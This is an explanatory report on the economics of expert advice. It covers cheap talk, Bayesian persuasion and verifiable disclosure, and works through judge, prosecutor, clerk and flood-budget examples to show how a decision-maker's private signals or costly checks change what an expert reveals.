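# Decision-makers' independent information as a check on persuasion by experts

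## Experts, decision-makers and independent information

Decision-makers often depend on experts who know more than they do and have slightly different goals. Economists study this problem with models of strategic communication, in which one party has information, another chooses an action, and both care about the result. Some economists study what changes when the decision-maker also has some information of her own.

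Suppose a minister has to set the budget for a flood barrier. The right figure is between nothing and 100 million pounds, and at first she has no reason to think any figure in that range more likely than another. The agency that would build the barrier has surveyed the river and knows the right figure exactly. But because it likes to build, it would prefer her to spend 10 million pounds more than the right figure, whatever that is. The minister also has river levels that a retired lock-keeper recorded over thirty years, which the agency has never seen.

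In these models, the agency is the expert, or sender, and the minister is the decision-maker, or receiver. The extra 10 million is the expert's bias. The notebooks are independent information, meaning information about the matter that the expert neither supplies nor controls. They are also a private signal, because the minister already has them and the agency cannot see them.

The notebooks would help the minister if the agency's advice stayed the same. But an agency that knows she has them may advise her differently, and if it tells her less, she could end up worse off than a minister with no notebooks. The effect depends largely on what the expert can do with his knowledge, which the literature models in three standard ways.

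### What the expert can do

In cheap talk, an expert gives up nothing by offering advice, nobody can verify it, and no earlier promise binds the expert. The agency can name any figure it likes. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, consider cheap talk the more natural model of most advice, such as a broker's to an investor, because experts can seldom commit credibly to a rule for what they will reveal.

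In Bayesian persuasion, the expert commits in advance to a rule for what information will be revealed in each case, and he cannot depart from it afterwards. Drug trials involve a similar commitment in practice, since the company chooses the test but not the result. As Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a company has to submit the design of a trial to the US Food and Drug Administration before it gathers any data, and departing from the design invalidates the study.

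Under verifiable disclosure, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced separately in 1981, the expert can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of a pianist who can prove by playing that she plays at least that well, but cannot prove that she is not holding back. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers intermediate cases, in which the expert can lie but faces a penalty for lying.

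### The judge and the prosecutor

In the best-known example of Bayesian persuasion, a prosecutor tries to convince a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report whatever the investigation finds.

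Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 times. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and is right every time. The prosecutor's best investigation is between these two and has two possible results, incriminating and exculpatory. Every guilty defendant gets the incriminating result. Each innocent defendant gets it with probability 3/7, so 30 of the 70 do. The other 40 get the exculpatory result.

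The judge knows all of this and uses Bayes' rule to update her belief that the defendant is guilty. Her new belief equals the probability that a defendant is guilty and gets this result, divided by the probability that any defendant, guilty or innocent, gets it.

P(guilty | incriminating) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

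The prosecutor cannot obtain convictions more than 60 percent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the judge's possible beliefs in guilt after the investigation, weighted by how often each arises, must average to 0.3. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5. If she convicts with probability q, then 0.5q cannot exceed 0.3, so q cannot exceed 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit if the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits and has a belief of exactly 0.5 whenever she convicts.

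The judge gains nothing from the exercise. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which makes 70 right verdicts, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing. She now imprisons 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones, and the model treats these errors as equally bad, though a real court would not. The result also assumes that she has no other source of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that at a belief of exactly 0.5, even a little more evidence would be worth having.

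With only two possible verdicts, neither the judge nor the prosecutor can gain unless the other loses. If one more innocent defendant receives exculpatory rather than incriminating evidence, the judge reaches one more correct verdict and the prosecutor loses a conviction. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that persuasion with two actions is always efficient in this sense, and shows that with more than two it can be inefficient, so that both sides could gain from a different arrangement.

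The prosecutor's power comes from commitment, and changing only what he can do shows how much. Suppose he knows whether the defendant is guilty and can say anything he likes. If some statement led the judge to convict, he would make it in every case, so it would carry no information and she would acquit everyone. Suppose instead that he has proof of guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and cannot fabricate it. He will always produce the proof when he has it, so the judge can infer that the defendant is innocent if he produces none.

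| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything (cheap talk) | 0 | 70 |
| Commit to an investigation (Bayesian persuasion) | 60 | 70 |
| Withhold proof but not forge it (verifiable disclosure) | 30 | 100 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the expert more than commitment does, so sixty is the ceiling for those other forms too.

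The last row is an example of what economists call unraveling. In Sobel's general account, the expert with the best evidence shows it, so the expert with the next best must show his or be taken to have something worse, and so on down. This requires both sides to agree on what counts as better evidence and the decision-maker to know that the expert has some. If a prosecutor might honestly have found nothing, the decision-maker can't tell from his silence whether he is withholding evidence.

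An expert with fixed aims can sometimes convey more by talk alone than the prosecutor can. In *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) describe a policymaker who can adopt policy 0, adopt policy 1 or do nothing. He starts from even odds and adopts a policy only if he is at least 60 percent sure that it fits. Whichever policy fits, the expert gets 4 from policy 1, 3 from policy 0 and 1 from nothing. By talk alone she can secure an average of 3. When she recommends policy 1, the policymaker ends up exactly 60 percent sure and adopts it only two times in three, so she does no better than if she had said that policy 0 was right. With commitment she could average about 3.8.

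### How bias coarsens advice

Unlike the prosecutor, the flood agency has aims that depend on the truth. It wants more spending when more is needed, though always slightly more than is needed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much useful advice is possible when an expert and a decision-maker partly agree in this way.

The agency cannot credibly report exact figures. If the minister believed them, the agency would add 10 million to each, and if she learned to subtract 10 million, it would add 20 million. In equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its strategy alone, the agency divides the range of possible figures into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. These vague reports can be honest because they lead to budgets that are far apart, so an agency that exaggerates risks getting a much larger budget than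 even it wants.

The intervals follow from one condition. Suppose that each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal figure. On hearing an interval, the minister spends its midpoint. An agency whose true figure falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above, so the two midpoints must lie equally far from its own ideal. Write t₁, t₂ and t₃ for three successive boundaries and b for the bias. The agency at t₂ wants t₂ + b, and the condition reduces to

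t₃ − t₂ = (t₂ − t₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 10 million, two intervals fit, and they meet at 30. If the agency reports "under 30", the minister spends 15, and if it reports "over 30", she spends 65. An agency whose true figure is 30 would like her to spend 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65. Three intervals do not fit, because the second would be 40 longer than the first and the third 80 longer than the first, and those differences alone add up to 120, which exceeds the full range of 100.

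Halving the bias to 5 allows three intervals, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. With a bias of 25 or more, not even two are possible, so the minister has no reason to believe anything the agency says. Her typical error (the root-mean-square distance between what she spends and what she should have spent) is about 29 million with no advice, 18 million with advice from an agency whose bias is 10, and 13 million when the bias is 5.

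The general theorem is similar. As Sobel states it, there is a maximum number of intervals, and an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. Under a further assumption that the leading examples satisfy, the maximum rises as the two parties' preferences come closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof, but the result still holds, and they supplied a corrected proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

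The number of intervals can be as low as one. In that equilibrium, the minister ignores the agency, and the agency, knowing this, has no reason to say anything meaningful. Economists call this babbling, and it is always possible under cheap talk, even when the two parties want exactly the same thing. The theory therefore gives an upper limit on what advice can achieve but does not by itself show that anyone will reach it. Theorists usually study the equilibrium with the most intervals, which both parties would choose beforehand, and later refinements of the model give some further grounds for picking it. Claims that some change makes advice better or worse tend to assume this equilibrium.

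Commitment would change the agency's position too, but unlike the prosecutor, an agency that could bind itself in advance would choose to reveal everything. The minister knows the agency's bias and allows for it, so on average the agency gets 10 million less than it wants however it reports, and vagueness only adds errors that both sides dislike. Kamenica and Gentzkow find something similar for a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the right policy and a fixed extreme one. However extreme the fixed policy is, he pays for a fully revealing study if the right policy has more than half the weight, and for no study if it has less than half.

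### Comparing and combining sources

The lock-keeper's notebooks may be good or poor, and comparing sources requires a standard. By the usual one, from the statistician David Blackwell, one source is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever her aims, would find it at least as useful. Equivalently, one could produce the second source by adding noise to the first, which economists call garbling. The prosecutor's investigation is a garbling of a perfect one because one could reproduce it by taking the perfect results and relabelling three in every seven innocent defendants, chosen at random, as guilty.

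This standard leaves many pairs of sources unranked. The minister does better with the less biased agency's three-interval advice than with the more biased agency's two-interval advice. But an official who needed to know only whether the figure was above 30 would prefer the two intervals, because 30 falls in the middle of one of the three.

The minister's interim belief is what she thinks after hearing the agency's advice and before using her own information. She can then use Bayes' rule to add the evidence from the notebooks, which is easiest to calculate in odds. Say the advice leaves her at even odds that the river needs a large barrier, and the notebooks show a pattern that is three times as likely if it does as if it does not. Her odds become three to one, a belief of 0.75. Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if the agency's report and the notebooks are independent given the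 truth about the river. If the agency had drawn on the same notebooks, she would be counting them twice.

### How independent information arrives, and what it does

The minister already has her notebooks when the agency speaks. The agency knows roughly how good they are but not what they show, so it has to choose advice that suits the whole range of beliefs she might already hold. If she instead had no notebooks but could commission a survey after hearing the advice, the agency could influence whether she did so, since a survey is worth its price only to someone who is still in doubt. Or she might turn to another adviser, who has interests of his own. Sobel shows that two advisers who both know the truth will both report it if the decision-maker can respond to any disagreement between them with an action that neither prefers to the result of honesty.

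A decision-maker's own information can affect the outcome in three ways, however she gets it. First, it directly helps her choose better given the same advice. This effect is never negative, because she can always ignore the information. Second, it may push the expert to reveal more, if a vague or slanted report no longer persuades someone who can compare it with other evidence. Third, it may crowd out the expert's advice, so that she learns less from the expert than she would have without it.

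In their review of cheap-talk models with an informed decision-maker, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky report that her private information typically hinders communication, and that advice tends to become coarser as her information becomes more accurate. In a model they cite by Ishida and Shimizu, sufficiently accurate private information leaves no informative equilibrium, even when the two parties' preferences are close. Part of the reason is that fear of overshooting discourages the agency from exaggerating. If the minister can use her notebooks to correct towards the truth, exaggeration becomes less dangerous and more tempting.

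Whether she is worse off overall depends on how much she gives up. The agency's advice, though biased, cuts her typical error from 29 million to 18 million. If having the notebooks meant she got no advice from the agency, the notebooks alone would have to cut her error to 18 million for her to be no worse off.

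## When the decision-maker already holds a private signal

The judge in the earlier example relied only on the prosecutor's investigation. Suppose she also has a clerk who reads each file and tells her in private whether he thinks the defendant is guilty. The clerk has no stake in the verdict. He is right with probability q, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and his mistakes are independent of the investigation's. The prosecutor knows how reliable the clerk is but not what he told the judge. Everything else stays the same, including the judge's threshold of 0.5 for convicting.

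The clerk cannot raise the conviction rate above the 60 percent that the prosecutor gets when the judge has no clerk. In that case, the prosecutor could hire an equally reliable clerk himself and publish the clerk's opinion with the other results. This would reproduce anything he could achieve against a judge who has a clerk, so he can do at least as well against a judge who doesn't. Arieli and colleagues observe that an expert who can commit would already be supplying any extra information that helped him.

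Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, proves this for a general class of models with two actions. He also shows that the decision-maker is never worse off with a private signal than with none. This is easy to see for the judge, because the prosecutor's investigation was worth nothing to her in the first place. But the result does not imply that a decision-maker is better off with a better signal than with a worse one.

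### The judge and her clerk

The figures for the judge and her clerk are this report's own calculations, though Kolotilin works through a very similar example about a school and an employer.

If the clerk thinks the defendant innocent, the judge multiplies her odds of guilt by (1 − q)/q, so she convicts only if her interim belief, formed before she heard his opinion, was at least q. If he thinks the defendant guilty, she multiplies her odds by q/(1 − q), and an interim belief of 1 − q is enough to convict. The prosecutor therefore has three interim beliefs worth aiming for. At 0 the judge always acquits, at 1 − q she convicts only if the clerk says guilty, and at q she convicts whatever the clerk says.

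Suppose the judge has a clerk who is right about a defendant's guilt 60 percent of the time. If an investigation raises the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt only to 0.5, she will acquit when the clerk thinks the defendant is innocent, so the prosecutor has to raise it to 0.6. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones still get the incriminating result, but only 20 innocent ones can get it, since 30/50 = 0.6. The judge convicts 50 people instead of 60, and 80 of her verdicts are right instead of 70.

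With a clerk who is right 70 percent of the time, the incriminating result has to be stronger still. As long as the prosecutor aims for an interim belief of q, the rates are

convictions = 0.3/q

right verdicts = 1 − (0.3/q − 0.3) = 1.3 − 0.3/q

At q = 0.7 these come to about 43 percent and 87.1 percent. Yet the clerk never changes a verdict. When the investigation incriminates the defendant, the judge convicts even if the clerk disagrees, and when it clears the defendant, she knows he is innocent and acquits. The clerk would not help her without the prosecutor either. If the clerk said "guilty", her probability of guilt would rise only from 0.3 to 0.5, where convicting and acquitting are equally likely to be right, so she would get 70 verdicts in 100 right with or without him.

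A signal can therefore constrain an expert even if the decision-maker never acts on it. If the court dismissed the clerk, it would reach 17 fewer right verdicts in every 100, even though counting the verdicts he had changed would suggest that it didn't need him.

The clerk's opinion limits the prosecutor only if he can't see it before choosing an investigation. If he could, he would design a different investigation for each opinion and bring the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5 each time. With the 70 percent clerk, he would again win 60 convictions in 100 cases, and the judge would again reach 70 right verdicts.

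### When a better signal makes the judge worse off

A more reliable clerk is harder for the prosecutor to overrule. The judge's interim beliefs must still average 0.3, so a higher belief in one case leaves less for the others. Raising the belief to q guarantees a conviction, which yields 1/q convictions per unit of belief. Raising it only to 1 − q leads to a conviction if the clerk says guilty, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), so each unit yields 2q convictions on average. The second option yields more when 2q exceeds 1/q, which is when q is above 1/√2, or about 0.707. The prosecutor then prefers to let the clerk decide some cases.

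Suppose the clerk is right 80 percent of the time and 90 of 300 defendants are guilty. The probability of guilt must average 0.3 across the cases the prosecutor presents, so he can't bring every case to 0.2. Instead, he brings one case in six to 0.8 and the rest to 0.2.

- The stronger result covers 50 defendants, 40 guilty and 10 innocent. The judge convicts them all.
- The weaker result covers the other 250, of whom 50 are guilty. The clerk says guilty for 40 of those 50 and for 40 of the 200 innocent ones, and the judge convicts these 80.

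She convicts 130 of the 300 people, or about 43 percent. She is right about 80 of the guilty and 160 of the innocent, so 240 of her verdicts, or 80 percent, are correct. She would be right just as often if she ignored the prosecutor and followed the clerk.

| Clerk's accuracy | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 with no prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clerk | 60 | 70 | 70 |
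| 0.6 | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 42.9 | 87.1 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 43.8 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 43.3 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 38.5 | 90 | 90 |

By Blackwell's standard, the 80 percent clerk is more informative than the 70 percent clerk, and a judge with no prosecutor would prefer him. With the prosecutor, however, she gets seven fewer verdicts right in every 100 than she would with the 70 percent clerk. Any clerk whose accuracy is between about 71 and 87 percent leaves her worse off than the 70 percent clerk does. Secretly ignoring the better clerk would not help her, because the prosecutor would still design his investigation for a judge who listens. To avoid the loss, she would have to replace the clerk with a less accurate one and make sure the prosecutor knew.

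The prosecutor does slightly better against the 80 percent clerk than against the 70 percent one. The judge gives more weight to a "guilty" from a more reliable clerk, so the prosecutor needs to add less. But ten guilty defendants in the 300 now go free because the clerk got them wrong, although both the judge and the prosecutor would rather have convicted them.

In Kolotilin's model, a school chooses what to put on transcripts to persuade an employer to hire a student who has a 20 percent chance of being good. The employer also interviews the student, and hires if he thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. When interviews are unreliable, the school makes a good grade informative enough to persuade the employer even after a bad interview. Once interview accuracy passes 0.707, the school inflates grades so much that a good one persuades the employer only after a good interview. The employer's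 gain then drops to zero, and the school's success rate rises from about 28 percent to 32 percent as interview accuracy increases to 0.8. Kolotilin suggests that employers may benefit from unreliable job interviews, because they push schools to produce more informative transcripts.

The sudden drop at 0.707 arises because the private signal in these examples can take only two values, but harm is possible more generally. Kolotilin proves that if the truth has two possible values and the decision-maker would not act without persuasion, there are always two private signals such that the more informative one hurts her and helps the expert. When the information is public, the expert can fit his disclosure to it, and Kolotilin finds that more information never hurts the decision-maker and never helps the expert.

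### Asking the decision-maker what she knows

The prosecutor might try to get around the secrecy by offering the judge a choice of investigations. If her choice depended on whether her clerk had said "guilty" or "innocent", he could tailor the evidence to what she knew. With two possible truths and two possible verdicts, offering a choice gains him nothing over a single investigation. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) attributes this result to Bergemann and Morris, who also showed that the two approaches may not be equivalent when there are more than two possible truths.

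In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion for a different kind of private information. Imagine a minister deciding whether to build a flood barrier whose benefit could be anything from 0 to 1. She builds only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, which depends on what else she could do with the money and is known only to her. Unlike the lock-keeper's notebooks, this private information is about her own priorities, not the river. The agency could ask for her threshold and choose what to disclose based on her answer, but she might lie to get more useful information.

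The proof uses the expected payoffs of ministers with different thresholds. Under any menu of disclosures, each minister picks the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. The expected payoff from each option is a straight line when plotted against the threshold, so the best available payoff is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is a convex curve. This curve cannot fall below a minister's payoff with no advice or rise above her payoff if she knew the truth. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single disclosure rule, the same for all ministers, can produce any convex curve between those limits. The slope of the curve gives the probability that each minister builds, and that probability and her payoff together determine the agency's payoff. The agency can therefore achieve with a single rule anything it can achieve with a menu.

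The result requires two actions and payoffs that are linear in the state. Kolotilin and colleagues show in an online supplement that with more than two actions, tailoring can generally produce outcomes for the decision-maker that no single rule can match. A minister who also chooses the height of the barrier has more than two actions. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) extends the equivalence to a decision-maker who has to make an effort to take in what the expert discloses.

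### What the expert hides

Kolotilin and colleagues also work out which single rule is best for the expert. Often it is what they call upper censorship, where the expert reveals the exact state if it is below some cutoff and otherwise says only that it is above the cutoff. A school would follow this rule if it reported exact marks for weaker students and gave everyone else an A.

An expert who wants approval may be precise about bad news and vague about good news because the chance of approval does not rise evenly with the expected benefit. If most ministers' thresholds lie near the middle of the range, the chance that an unknown minister builds rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. While the curve is getting steeper, the agency gains by spreading the minister's beliefs apart, so it reveals the exact state. Once the curve starts to flatten, the agency gains by averaging,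 so it groups the best states with moderately good ones. In the moderate states, this raises the minister's expected benefit to a level that persuades most ministers.

Upper censorship is optimal for every prior and every degree of sympathy between the two parties if and only if the distribution of thresholds is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. The normal and uniform distributions are both log-concave. When upper censorship is optimal, the expert reveals more if the two parties' interests become more aligned. He also reveals more if every decision-maker becomes harder to persuade, as the prosecutor did when facing the 70 percent clerk.

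Kolotilin and colleagues apply their results to a government that decides which media outlets may broadcast. Under the conditions they give, the government's best policy is to permit every outlet that is loyal enough and ban the rest. The best policy is the same whether citizens can follow every permitted outlet or only one, because the government gains nothing by letting each citizen choose from a menu of signals.

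If the private signal concerns the state itself, as the notebooks do, the best rule can be quite different. In Guo and Shmaya's example, an online platform wants a customer to buy a product. The product's quality s is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the customer gains s − 3/4 by buying. If he has no information of his own, the platform tells him only whether quality is above 1/2. The average quality above 1/2 is 3/4, so he buys half the time and gains nothing on average.

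Now suppose the customer has an impression of the product, which is favourable with probability s and unfavourable otherwise. Under the platform's best rule, he buys products in a band of qualities around 3/4 whatever his impression. He buys products on either side of this band only if his impression is favourable, and the platform does not tell him which side a product is on. Solved numerically, the inner band runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.88, and the two outer parts run from 0.45 to 0.66 and from 0.88 to 1. The platform makes a sale about 45 percent of the time instead of 50.

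The platform loses few sales by grouping the best products with mediocre ones, because most customers already have a favourable impression of the best products and buy them anyway. The quality of the best products also makes the mixed group worth buying from for customers with a favourable impression. The middling products need the platform's explicit support. Guo and Shmaya relate this to Mayzlin and Shin's argument that advertisements for very good and very bad products tend to leave out specific attributes, while those for middling products include them.

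With more than two possible impressions, the pattern becomes a set of nested intervals: the range over which a customer buys contains the range for any less optimistic customer. This pattern remains optimal even if the platform can ask customers for their impressions and respond differently to each. The restriction to two actions matters here too, since *Optimal disclosure of information* (2023) notes that nested structures that are optimal with two actions can be suboptimal in the related setting it studies.

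### News that arrives over time

In these models, the decision-maker has all her private information before she acts. Bizzotto and Vigier (2020), in *Can a Better Informed Listener be Easier to Persuade?*, find that better news can help the expert when the decision-maker can wait for it. In their model, a lobbyist can meet a politician up to three times, and public news arrives between meetings. The politician can accept a proposal, reject it or wait. Delay hurts both players, and the lobbyist cannot promise in advance what she will reveal at later meetings.

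To win approval at the first meeting, the lobbyist must make acting now more attractive than waiting. The politician might wait for the news or for what the lobbyist would reveal at the second meeting. She would like to commit to revealing nothing useful then, but she cannot. Better news can solve this problem. If the news is good enough, she will prefer to hold back at the second meeting and try to persuade him at the third, so the second meeting offers him nothing worth waiting for.

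Bizzotto and Vigier illustrate this with a discount factor of 0.89, so a payoff one period later is worth 89 percent as much. The change happens when the news becomes about 70 percent accurate. Their equations imply that just below that accuracy, the politician accepts at the first meeting only if he is about 70 percent sure that the proposal is right, while just above it, 65 percent is enough. A politician who starts out 67 percent sure would accept at once with the more accurate news, but with the less accurate news he would do so only if the lobbyist gave him more evidence.

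The limit that applied to the prosecutor also applies to the lobbyist. The politician never accepts if he is less than 50 percent sure, so she cannot do better than she would with no news at all. But if there is already some news, she can benefit when it improves. This benefit disappears if there are only two meetings, or if a single piece of news can settle the question.

### Experts who have to learn what the decision-maker knows

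The prosecutor had to know how reliable the clerk was to design his investigation. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, drop that assumption. Their expert faces a long series of similar decisions by someone who consults the same outside source each time, much as an online marketplace serves customers who all read one review site. The expert does not know how accurate the source is and never sees its reports. He sees only the true state and the decision-maker's action.

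The expert can learn about the decision-maker's outside source by varying the interim belief that his disclosures produce. Her behaviour stays constant over a range of beliefs and then jumps, because each possible report from the source starts or stops changing her choice at a particular belief. The position of a jump shows how strongly that report moves her, and its size shows how often the source gives it. Suppose a prosecutor tried this on the judge whose clerk is right 80 percent of the time. He would see no convictions at interim beliefs below 0.2, some between 0.2 and 0.8, and only convictions from 0.8 upwards, and could infer the clerk's accuracy from this pattern.

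Vurankaya and Topcu prove that over T decisions, the expert's total expected loss, compared with an expert who knew the source from the start, grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average loss per decision therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving this bound takes about 16 times as many decisions. They assume that the expert knows both parties' payoffs and the number of different reports the source can give, and that the source never changes. The time needed to compute the final disclosure rule can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

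Whether the judge loses by being studied in this way depends on how accurate her clerk is. If the prosecutor does not know about the clerk, he will bring the judge to a belief of 0.5 in 60 cases out of 100. Half of those defendants are guilty, and the clerk, who is right with probability q, will decide their cases. The investigation clears the other 40 defendants, all of them innocent, so the judge gets 40 + 60q verdicts right. With the 70 percent clerk that is 82, and it rises to 87 once the prosecutor finds out about him and strengthens the evidence. With the 80 percent clerk it falls from 88 to 80. A judge with the better clerk would therefore have reason to hide him, but the decision-maker in Vurankaya and Topcu's model decides each case on its own and does not try to disguise what she knows.

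## When the decision-maker can investigate after hearing the expert

Decision-makers often hear from the expert first and then decide whether to investigate. A politician who has read a tobacco company's research can order her own study, and a buyer who has test-driven a used car can pay a mechanic to inspect it. Doing so takes time or money, so the expert can influence whether they investigate by leaving them more or less doubtful.

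Suppose the judge has no clerk but can pay to find out for certain whether a defendant is guilty. The check costs c, on a scale where a right verdict is worth 1. After seeing the result of the prosecutor's investigation, she decides whether to order the check. The prosecutor knows c.

### A check the judge never orders

Suppose the evidence brings her interim belief in guilt to μ, which is at least 0.5. If she convicts at once, she is right with probability μ, so her expected payoff is μ. If she checks first, she is certain to be right, but the check reduces her payoff by c, to 1 − c. She therefore convicts without checking only if μ is at least 1 − c. When c is below 0.5, the prosecutor's old incriminating result, which left her belief at exactly 0.5, would lead her to check and acquit the half of these defendants who are innocent. He gets more convictions by making the evidence strong enough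 that she convicts without checking.

To do that, he has to raise her belief to 1 − c whenever he wants a conviction, and clear everyone else. Her beliefs must still average 0.3, so he can manage this in 0.3/(1 − c) of all cases. Guilty defendants account for 0.3 of all cases, and the remaining convictions are wrongful:

wrongful convictions = 0.3/(1 − c) − 0.3 = 0.3c/(1 − c)

| Cost of a check | Belief needed to convict | Convictions per 100 | Wrongful convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 |
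|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

These figures are this report's own calculations. Counting defendants confirms the top row. Of 300 defendants, 90 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all 90 along with 10 innocent ones, so the judge is 90 percent sure that each of these 100 is guilty. Checking all 100 would correct 10 wrong verdicts, but the checking itself would be as bad for her as 10 wrong verdicts. She gains nothing by checking, so she convicts them all.

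The judge orders no checks at any of these costs, so a court reviewing its spending might well close the investigations office. The prosecutor would then go back to evidence that only just persuades, and if checks had cost 0.1, wrongful convictions would rise from 3.3 to 30 in every 100 cases. If a smaller cut caused a backlog that raised the cost of a check from 0.1 to 0.3, wrongful convictions would nearly quadruple, even though the judge would still order no checks.

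A lack of investigations doesn't necessarily mean that the power to investigate is useful, though. A judge whose checks cost 0.6 would never order one either, and the prosecutor could ignore them. Both courts would have no investigations on record, so to tell them apart, someone would need to know what a check would cost or how many of the people in prison were innocent.

The judge also benefits from the prosecutor here. If each check is as bad for her as 0.1 wrong verdicts, then on her own she would check all 100 defendants and get every verdict right, but the checks together would be as bad for her as 10 wrong verdicts. With the prosecutor, she gets almost 97 verdicts right without checking anyone.

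### Why the expert gets there first

Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, study the same sequence of moves in a much more general setting. The expert commits to a disclosure rule, which costs him nothing. The decision-maker hears the result and forms her interim belief. She can then buy more information of any kind and strength, after which she acts. The price depends on how much uncertainty the purchase removes:

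cost = λ × (uncertainty before − average uncertainty after)

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If there are two possible truths and she gives one of them probability p, her entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when she is certain and about 0.69 at even odds. The number λ is the cost of reducing her entropy by one unit. This cost rule comes from research on rational inattention, but here it applies only to her own inquiries, not to taking in what the expert discloses.

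Under this rule, a judge who is exactly undecided always gains from a small enough inquiry, because its cost shrinks faster than its benefit. When applied to her case, the formulas in Matysková and Montes imply that she convicts without investigating only if her belief in guilt is at least 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)), and that wrongful convictions make up 0.3e^(−1/λ) of all cases. At λ = 1, going from even odds to certainty would cost her 0.69, which is more than the 0.5 she would gain. If her only option were to investigate until she was certain, the prosecutor could ignore the possibility that she would investigate, and there would be 30 wrongful convictions per 100 cases. Because she can also gather a little evidence, he has to bring her belief to 0.73, which reduces wrongful convictions to 11 per 100 cases.

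Matysková and Montes prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker never investigates. The expert could run the investigation she would otherwise run and tell her what it found, which would leave him no worse off and save her the cost. She would not want to investigate further after hearing his findings, because two inquiries in a row cost the same as a single inquiry that yields the same information. If some finding would have left her wanting to know more, she would have planned a longer investigation from the start.

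The expert can therefore do at least as well by keeping her from investigating as by letting her investigate, and he can often do better, as the prosecutor did. He also never gains when investigating becomes easier for her, because the set of beliefs at which she is willing to act without investigating can only shrink. That leaves him fewer ways to keep her from investigating.

Information from an unbiased expert can also displace the decision-maker's own inquiries. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, considers a central bank that publishes information to firms, which also pay for their own research. In his model, if the cost of research rises in proportion to its precision and firms care only about matching the truth, each extra unit of precision from the bank reduces the precision of the firms' own research by one unit. As long as the firms still do some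 research, they end up exactly as well informed as before, and the only benefit is what they save on research.

### When she can buy only one kind of test

The proof requires that information cost the decision-maker the same whatever she already believes. If inquiries become cheaper as she learns more, perhaps because she now knows whom to ask, then giving her the findings could prompt an investigation she would not otherwise have made. The proof also requires that she be free to choose any kind of investigation. The judge's conclusive check violates this condition, but the result still holds because the check leaves nothing more to find out. If the decision-maker can buy only one imperfect test, however, the expert may prefer that she use it.

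Matysková and Montes show this with a seller and a buyer who can pay for a test of fixed accuracy. The same thing happens to the judge if her only source is the 80 percent clerk and she has to pay a fee each time she asks him. These figures are also this report's own:

| Clerk's fee | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 | Right verdicts minus fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 80 | 80 |
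| 0.05 | 41.5 | 79.5 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 42.9 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

When the fee is low, the prosecutor still lets the clerk decide most cases. As the fee rises, the judge needs stronger evidence before she will consult the clerk, which makes relying on the clerk less productive for the prosecutor. She also becomes more willing to convict without asking. At a fee of about 0.064, the prosecutor switches to evidence strong enough that the judge does not consult the clerk. A judge who faces a fee of 0.1 therefore does better than one whose clerk is free, even though she never pays the fee.

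Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, study this problem for certifiers, who use both an applicant's disclosures and their own tests to decide whether to approve the applicant. A certifier who cannot commit to how much she will test may get less disclosure from applicants. Given a choice between two tests, she may prefer to commit to the more expensive or less accurate one. In a 2019 version of the paper, they suggest that committing to simple testing rules can help.

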